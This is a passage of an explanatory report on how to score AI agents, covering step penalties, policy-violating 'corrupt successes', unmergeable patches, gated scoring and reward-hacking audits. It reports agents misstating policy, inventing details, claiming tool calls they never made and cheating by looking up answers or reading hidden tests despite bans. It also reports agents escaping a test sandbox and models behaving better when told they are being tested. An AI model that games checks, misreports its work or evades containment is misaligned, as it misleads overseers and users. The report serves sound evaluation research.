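$$\text{reward} = s - \lambda t,$$

where $s$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $t$ is the number of steps. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, continuing for another 30 steps pays off only if the agent's chance of success rises by more than 30 percentage points. An agent at the start of training rarely succeeds at anything, so it can most easily raise its reward by stopping at once. If it does, it may never try the longer runs that would have taught it to succeed.

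*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of this outcome for tool calls, because strong penalties early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether rather than to use them when they help. The paper also objects to small fixed limits on tool calls, which can cut off valid solutions to complex problems. Both arguments fit the arithmetic above, but neither shows how often these possible problems occur.

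A reward based on success weighted by path length (SPL) would give a failed run zero whatever its length, so an agent with any chance of success would gain nothing by giving up. The agent would still have a reason to skip a check if the added steps lowered its expected score more than the added chance of success raised it.

Agents can also learn to stop early even when steps aren't penalized. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short runs stopped too soon, even when they had more steps available. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct penalty for early stopping, which deducts 0.1 from an agent's reward if it exits before making a minimum number of tool calls. An agent that reaches the step limit gets zero but no further deduction. An agent could meet the minimum with pointless calls, but it would still need to pass the task's tests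 to earn the main reward.

The clearest measured result comes from *RLVP* (2026), which tested a narrower penalty. Agents lost reward for specific destructive actions, while completing the task remained the main source of reward. They took one sixth as many destructive actions as agents rewarded for the outcome alone, and issued more productive commands overall, so they had not simply become passive. The result held across five training runs with different random starting points. *RLVP* recommends that developers penalize a concrete action that a program can verify, rather than a lack of progress, and also reward the acceptable alternative. A penalty on every step does neither, because it reduces the reward as much for looking up an order as for deleting one.

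## Can a run score as a success when the work was not properly done?

An agent asked to update a delivery address might break the shop's rules by skipping the lookup and changing the address without checking that the order is still pending. It might also misinform the customer by promising delivery on Tuesday when no record gives a date. If the order happens to be pending, the final database is still correct and the run passes.

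A run can also pass the check but produce something nobody can use. For example, a patch may pass every test and still be so hard to maintain that the project's owners would refuse it.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a *corrupt success* if it reaches the required end state through a violation. They work for Amadeus, a travel technology company, and their method is called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It separates what an agent reads, what it changes and what it says, and checks whether these agree with one another and with the written policy. A run has to meet six conditions. The examples below show how an address change could violate each one and still leave the database correct:

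| Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Actions follow the policy | The agent skips a confirmation that the policy requires |
| Statements about the policy are true | It invents a rule against changing an address twice |
| Claims about actions match the tool calls | It says it has checked with the courier but called no tool |
| Reported details match the records | It gives a delivery date that is in no record |
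| The agent respects the customer's wishes | It keeps offering options the customer has ruled out |
| The agent deals with every direct question | It never says whether the change costs extra |

A language model, GPT-5, reads the policy, the correct solution and the full log, and decides whether the run met each condition. Let $g_j$ be 1 if the run meets condition $j$ and 0 if it does not. With $s$ as the benchmark's own verdict, the new score is

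$$s' = s\,g_1\,g_2\,g_3\,g_4\,g_5\,g_6.$$

Under *gated scoring*, a run counts as a success only if it passes the original check and meets every condition. The results are multiplied, so one violation makes the score zero.

Cao and colleagues tested three models on the original shop and airline benchmark, τ-bench, with four runs per task. The share of corrupt successes follows from the two success rates:

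| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate, gated | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | pass^4, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
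| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

On retail tasks, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi, but a lower one once the gate applies. GPT-5 could do most of the retail tasks by the rules, but not reliably. It handled 87% of them properly in at least one of four runs, but only 24% in all four.

The number of steps does not show whether the work was properly done. On airline tasks, the three models averaged between 23.1 and 23.2 turns per run, counting reads, changes and messages, but their gated success rates were 44%, 30% and 9%.

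The models also broke different rules. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action that the policy did not allow. It also repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it, then never called the tool. Kimi mostly misstated the policy. Mistral miscalculated refunds and made up flight details. Newer models may well have lower rates of corrupt success, but an ordinary success rate would not show whether they do.

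A program can detect one kind of procedural fault without a language model. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, replay an agent's tool calls in order and note the first one that the software would reject, for instance because it refers to a record that does not exist yet. In one test, an agent using GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan. It succeeded on 94% of tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls, so at least half of its successful runs must have included an invalid call. Checking the plan before the agent acted raised the share of runs without invalid calls to 94%.

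An invalid call is often less serious than a policy violation, because the software rejects the call and the agent can try again. It matters more when a failed call costs money or delays a person.

### Does every violation matter?

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher share of flawed successes. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check each run against them. For the airline in τ²-bench, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

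AgentPex found violations in one of the perfect runs, though few customers would call the job botched. A customer with seven reservations suspected that some were duplicates. The agent looked up all seven, found the clashes and canceled the two that she chose. AgentPex flagged four messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool, which the instructions forbid. It also flagged a remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the agent is not supposed to offer opinions. Finally, it flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, a step that came from a language model's predicted plan for the task rather than from the list of extracted rules.

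AgentPex found 723 violations in Claude's runs, and 449 of them were for writing text and calling a tool in the same message. The 83% figure does not separate runs that broke only this rule from runs that did something worse, so it is weak evidence of how often agents cause harm on the way to a correct result.

Counting violations can even rank agents in the wrong order. OpenAI's o4-mini never mixed text and tool calls, and it scored 80.6 out of 100 on the rules about the order of actions, compared with 59.2 for Claude. But o4-mini was the only one of the three models that changed accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times. A bank would surely consider that worse than mixing text and tool calls.

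Other cases are harder to judge. Claude did arithmetic itself 11 times when it was supposed to use a calculator tool, once correctly adding $248 and $259 to get $507. Sharma and colleagues ask whether this is a fault or a sensible shortcut, and note that instructions rarely distinguish what an agent must do from what it should normally do. The shop could settle the question by marking its rule as mandatory or optional.

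The judges that find these violations can also be wrong. Human annotators confirmed all 13 of the AgentPex violations they checked in one category, but the sample is so small that the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. Cao and colleagues have better evidence because they checked all 131 corrupt successes flagged in the airline tasks, and seven were false alarms. In some, the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims.

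The judge's seven errors are too few to explain the sharp drop in pass^4. The percentages fit 200 airline runs per model, with 296 successes across all models, so the judge passed 165 successes and wrongly flagged 7 of the 172 that were really clean. At that error rate of about 4%, an agent that did everything properly would still get a gated pass^4 of about 85%, far above GPT-5's 18%. The check covered only the runs that the judge had flagged, so it could not find violations that the judge missed. Any such violations would raise the true share of corrupt successes.

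The same reading revealed faults in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry the action out. Some runs passed only because the conversation ended at that point.

### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

In March 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, compared the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of open-source maintainers, who decide whether to merge proposed changes into a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

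METR divided the models' merge rates by that 68% to account for how much maintainers' decisions vary. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The published counts give a rough estimate of the merge rate. Each model attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 changes (56%) passed the tests. The unadjusted gap between the pass rate and the merge rate was 35 points, so maintainers would have merged about 21%. Dividing that by 0.68 gives 31%.

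This is the earlier correction for checker errors, with $a=0$ and $b=0.32$. It assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be between about 18 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real for these models, though its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

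Maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a test of what the code does cannot detect.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The review was artificial too, since maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

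The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current agents. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Test scores rose faster than merge rates by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among the models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

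An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a worse result. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood. But only four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The later study ignored missing tests, so the two results do not conflict.

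The 2025 study also estimated that each of the four passing changes needed about 26 minutes of repair, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. These changes were useful drafts, a category that a success rate does not include.

### Putting the maintainer's standard into the checker

Asking maintainers to read every change is too slow for routine testing. The coding company Cognition instead asked them to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks come from maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who each spent more than 40 hours per task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

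Some checks go beyond ordinary tests. To check the agent's own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original, faulty code, where they must fail. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model reviews style. The task's author checks whether the criteria are too lenient by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and whether they are too strict by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference.

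One task asks the agent to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function writes, the first line will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed even though it behaved correctly. It is debatable whether the patch deserves a zero, but reviewers do object to flaws of this kind, which tests cannot catch.

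Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent is expected to fix both. Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
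|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These scores differ from merge rates because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its runs, and possibly in many more.

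The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28. Stricter criteria may explain part of this, but the tasks also became larger and came from more projects, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. No maintainer reads the submitted changes, so the score is a prediction of what maintainers would decide. A study like METR's on the same changes would show how accurate that prediction is.

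### Work judged by the people who need it

Research, planning and design tasks often have no test to run. Epoch AI therefore gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They call this a failed task because a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

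The missing 35% can matter more than the rest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report would mislead a reader who relied on it, even if everything else in it were sound.

In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

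The "none on any task" result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. In October, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models can already do will always show models failing. It measures how far they are from acceptable on the remaining work, not what share of Epoch's work they could take over.

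A language model is a poor substitute for a human grader here, although grading by hand is expensive. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes GPT-5.5 faking an image of a 3D design. To detect the fake, a judge has to open the design file and inspect the geometry, which a model that cannot reliably operate the software will not do.

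### What a gate costs

A gate prevents good work on most conditions from hiding a failure on an important one. The price is that small shortfalls add up, as they do on any task with many requirements. In the retail runs by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 met each of the six conditions between 83% and 99% of the time. If violations were independent, it would meet all six in about 70% of runs. The checks' own errors add up in the same way:

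| Number of required conditions | Flawless runs that pass, if each check wrongly rejects 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 20 | 67% |

If a run must pass 20 checks, and each check accepts good work 98% of the time, about a third of flawless runs would fail. Adding a check therefore makes sense only if it catches enough bad runs to justify the good ones it will reject.

Gated scores can also become too low to compare. Mistral's gated pass^4 of 2% on airline tasks is one task out of 50, and Kimi's 6% is three. The ungated success rates and the separate results for each condition are more useful for comparing those two agents.

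Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a strict gate treats all violations alike, and they suggest weighting violations by risk. AgentPex uses a softer rule. It takes a weighted average of its scores but caps the result at the lowest score on a critical category. Suppose an agent scores 40 on one critical category and 100 on another, each with a weight of 3, and 100 on two lesser categories, each with a weight of 2. The average is 82, but the final score is 40. The agent that served the customer with the duplicate flights scored 85 under this rule and would have scored zero under a strict gate.

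The softer rule can lower the score twice for one lapse, because the ban on writing and calling a tool in the same message can fall under two of AgentPex's categories. Under a strict gate, the second penalty has no effect because the score is already zero.

Most of the work is in deciding which conditions a run must meet to pass. AgentPex checks a run for about two cents, but it takes its rules from the instructions, including the trivial ones. FrontierCode's maintainers chose their blockers one by one, spending more than 40 hours per task. A short list would probably be enough for most teams. A run should fail if the agent changes an account without checking the customer's identity, but not because it made a remark about the itinerary.

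## What happens when agents aim at the check instead of the task?

A corrupt success still produces the required result. An agent can also try to get the checker's approval without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking* or cheating. A lax checker can pass bad work even when the agent is not trying to exploit it.

An agent can cheat by finding an answer it was supposed to work out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro run in which an agent had to fix a fault in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Its workspace happened to contain both the finished fix and the hidden tests. The agent read them and submitted a patch identical to the finished fix. The patch was correct, but the run doesn't show whether the agent could have written it on its own.

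An agent can also fit its work to the visible examples, for instance by writing a program that returns the right outputs for those examples and nothing useful for any others. Or it can change a test or the code that calculates the score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark of machine-learning tasks that records tampering with the evaluator separately from access to held-out data. All of these methods can raise a success rate without any gain in ability.

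### An audit of 22 models

In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a practice system or a cipher to recover a secret string. The puzzles come from public contests held between 2022 and 2024, and the agents had a web search tool. The researchers work for Dreadnode, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform for running such agents.

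Each model attempted every puzzle once with no instruction about cheating, once with a ban on it, and once with a detailed ban and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The researchers analyzed 1,495 of the 1,518 runs, leaving out one model's 23 runs under the plain ban because the model mostly stopped without doing anything.

A language model read the record of every run, and a program searched the records for suspicious patterns. The model then rechecked the runs on which the two disagreed, and a person settled only the disagreements that remained.

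| Instruction | Passed | Passed without cheating | Cheated or tried to | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 37.1% |
| Ban | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% | 14.7% |
| Detailed ban with warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% | 5.9% |

Without any instruction against it, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Of the 167 runs with cheating, 161 involved searching the web for a solution. "Cheating" may be a harsh word for using an unrestricted search tool, but a puzzle doesn't measure an agent's skill if the agent looked up the answer. The runs with a ban are better evidence that agents break rules. In those runs, eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and on seven occasions an agent mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

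Kouremetis and colleagues treat the 26.1% as the models' genuine capability. By this standard, cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because it passed ten puzzles but solved only two without cheating. The standard probably underestimates the models, since an agent that looks up an answer might have solved the puzzle anyway. Under the plain ban, GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles without cheating, up from two, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20, up from eight.

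Across all models, the clean rate was 36.0% under the plain ban and 34.4% with the warning. The original pass rate therefore seems to have overstated ability by about 5 to 7 percentage points, not 15. Results for single models are less certain. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model on all 23 puzzles can differ by about four puzzles by chance.

The success rate depends on how evaluators score runs in which the agent cheated. Without any instruction, it is 41.5% if they count cheated passes as successes, 26.1% if they count them as failures, and 38.9% if they discard every run with cheating. Discarding runs could leave an easier set of tasks, because agents may cheat most on the hardest ones.

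METR (2026) found a much larger effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

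### Why did earlier audits find so little?

Kouremetis and colleagues cite two earlier audits of Cybench. In one, the US standards agency NIST found cheating in about 0.3% of logs. The other, called Meerkat, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. The most comparable figure in the new audit, 37.1% of passes, is about eleven times as high as Meerkat's.

The rates differ partly because the studies define cheating differently. Meerkat counted runs in which an agent succeeded by finding a published solution or overwriting tests. Kouremetis and colleagues count any search aimed at a solution, so they still count a pass as cheated if the agent searched, found nothing and then solved the puzzle by itself. They note that they also count failed attempts. This helps explain the 33.0% figure, but not the gap between 37.1% and 3.4%, because those two figures cover only successful runs.

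The conditions may matter more. With the detailed ban, cheating occurred in 11 of 185 passes (5.9%), and chance could explain the difference from Meerkat's 3.4%. If the earlier evaluations discouraged cheating or limited web access, that alone could explain most of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already suppress cheating, but they did not test this. Their choice of 23 medium puzzles and newer models may also have contributed to the gap.

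Depth of review may also explain the difference. When the researchers inspected several hundred records by hand, they found that the language model often overlooked signs of cheating in records longer than 100 messages. The average record had about 111 messages, so a single pass by a model would probably have missed some cases. But the researchers did not independently measure their judge's accuracy before the audit, so some of the extra cases could be false alarms. Applying both definitions to the same records would show how much each explanation contributes.

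The company's own summary is also less careful than the paper. Kouremetis (2026) writes on Dreadnode's website that the ban backfired on four models, which cheated more, but the paper attributes the increases it describes to chance.

Other audits from 2026 suggest that high rates are not unique to Dreadnode. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a review in which the coding company Cursor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditor model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another audit of Claude Opus on the same benchmark that put the share at 18% to 25%, though it counted only answers taken from the projects' version history. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models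 it tested on cybersecurity tasks.

### High scores on the examples, low scores on the rest

Fitting work to the examples is harder to call cheating, because an agent that stops as soon as the examples work may not have broken any rule. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the effect can be by asking coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs. The builder received a written requirement and two example cases to test against. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases, scoring each from 0 to 100.

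Eleven of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch ended with a score of 90 or more on the examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

Wang and colleagues traced 270 hidden-case runs and found that 58.1% scored zero because of a basic failure, nearly always an error or a timeout. That figure covers all the builds, not just the 11 with high example scores. If those 11 failed equally often, their runs without a basic failure averaged about 24 points, still far below 90.

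A later experiment gives a better estimate of how much of the drop came from outright failures. The researchers had all ten agents rebuilt, with 2.5 times as long for each case. The average score was 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, where a third of the runs produced no valid result. The remaining hidden-case runs must have averaged about 47. Outright failures therefore account for roughly 16 of the 39 points lost, and low scores on valid runs account for the other 23.

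Not all of those 23 points come from fitting to the examples. The hidden cases are designed to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so a builder that merely lacked time or skill would also lose points. The two causes also overlap, because an agent that can only handle its two examples may crash on a third case. One of the 11 high-scoring builds had the two example cases written into its code.

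Wang and colleagues also asked builders to improve existing agents. The examples and hidden cases came from the same pool. The improved agents gained 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the hidden cases. Part of the gap arose because the researchers kept the version with the highest example score, which favors lucky versions. But according to the records, builders also fitted agents to the examples in 14 of the 25 attempts. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that recognized familiar types of task by keyword and followed prepared instructions for them. That agent gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the hidden cases.

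Withholding the examples would not help. In a smaller test with three builds per condition, the PDF translator scored 0 on hidden cases when its builder had no examples and 34.3 when the builder had two. Four examples did no better than two.

### Why training can make cheating more common

If reinforcement learning rewards an agent for passing the checker, the agent gets the same reward whether it passes by cheating or by doing the task. NIST explains that developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

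The effect can build up quickly. In a simple form of training, developers keep the runs that passed and train the agent to imitate them. Let $x$ be the share of runs in which the agent cheats, $c$ the chance that cheating passes and $h$ the chance that honest work passes. After one round, the new share $x'$ satisfies

$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{x}{1-x}\cdot\frac{c}{h}.$$

Suppose the agent starts by cheating in 2% of runs, cheating passes 90% of the time and honest work passes 10% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds of cheating by nine:

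| Rounds of training | Runs with cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 22% |
| 2 | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% |

The success rate rises from 12% to 85%, although the agent is no better at honest work than when it started. The growth depends on the ratio $c/h$, so it is fastest on tasks the agent can hardly do. Real training changes behavior more gradually and usually improves honest work too, which slows the growth. If the agent never cheats at the start, training has no cheating to reinforce.

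Experiments support the general mechanism. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9% of cases. R1-Zero, which is DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more than V3 on the same tasks. This is only one pair of models, but they differ in fewer ways than models from different developers do.

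*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) found that models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also began to misbehave outside those tasks, sabotaging code and feigning agreement with their developers' aims. This behavior did not increase in training runs where the model did not learn to cheat.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large model on many of the company's real training tasks that were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and the behavior carried over to more serious misconduct. The researchers present the experiment as a plausible picture of training without their usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating, so it does not show how Anthropic's released models behave.

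Imitation can have a similar effect without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a model trained on examples of minor cheating began to cheat far more often on tasks where the harm was serious.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant:

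| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates in the table all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Newer models also seem to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the improvement isn't limited to the two leading companies, since Google's Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

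These rates are not comparable with Dreadnode's because the tasks and models differ, and because Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary to reach a goal, as when an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using. The developers also rank differently. In the Dreadnode test without instructions, Anthropic's models cheated in 44.2% of runs, more than any other developer's. But Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found the lowest rates in Claude models across eight settings, and the highest in Grok 4.

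A model might also cheat less only when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with one environment that offers a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

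This result comes from one environment, chosen because the model cheated there, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It shows that Fable 5.2 reacts to being told about a test, but not that the model recognized Gray Swan's test. On the wider benchmark that peralice is helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas Gray Swan found that both cheated 4.1% of the time. The newest models seem to cheat less often than their predecessors, but how much less depends heavily on the test.

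### Which remedies work?

Banning cheating takes almost no effort, and in the Dreadnode audit it did not reduce the number of honest solutions. The ban worked mainly on web searches, which fell from 161 runs to 25 with the detailed ban. Attempts to find the answer on the test machine itself rose from 15 runs to 20. That increase could be chance, but the ban clearly did not stop these attempts.

Blocking access to answers is more reliable than asking agents not to look at them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends running hidden tests in a separate environment that the agent cannot read, which would have prevented the copied Ansible patch. Closing such opportunities in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reduced exploits by 87.7%. Isolation can still fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment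 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Designers can look for weaknesses before they release a benchmark. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled a checklist of eight recurring flaws from past incidents. They audited ten well-known agent benchmarks and found that most would give a near-perfect score to an agent that had solved no tasks.

Hidden tests are good at exposing work that only fits the examples, as the *AgentSWE* results show, but they miss copied answers, because a correct copy passes them too. They may also add little when someone already reads the runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared methods of detecting cheating on programming problems and checked them against human review. A language model judging the solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

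Reading the runs is the only one of these methods that can catch a copied answer after the fact, but it takes a lot of work and needs a definition of cheating that readers can apply consistently. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent takes one. The resulting count is clear but covers only the planted shortcuts. A model that recognizes a planted shortcut as a test might also avoid it and still take a real one elsewhere.
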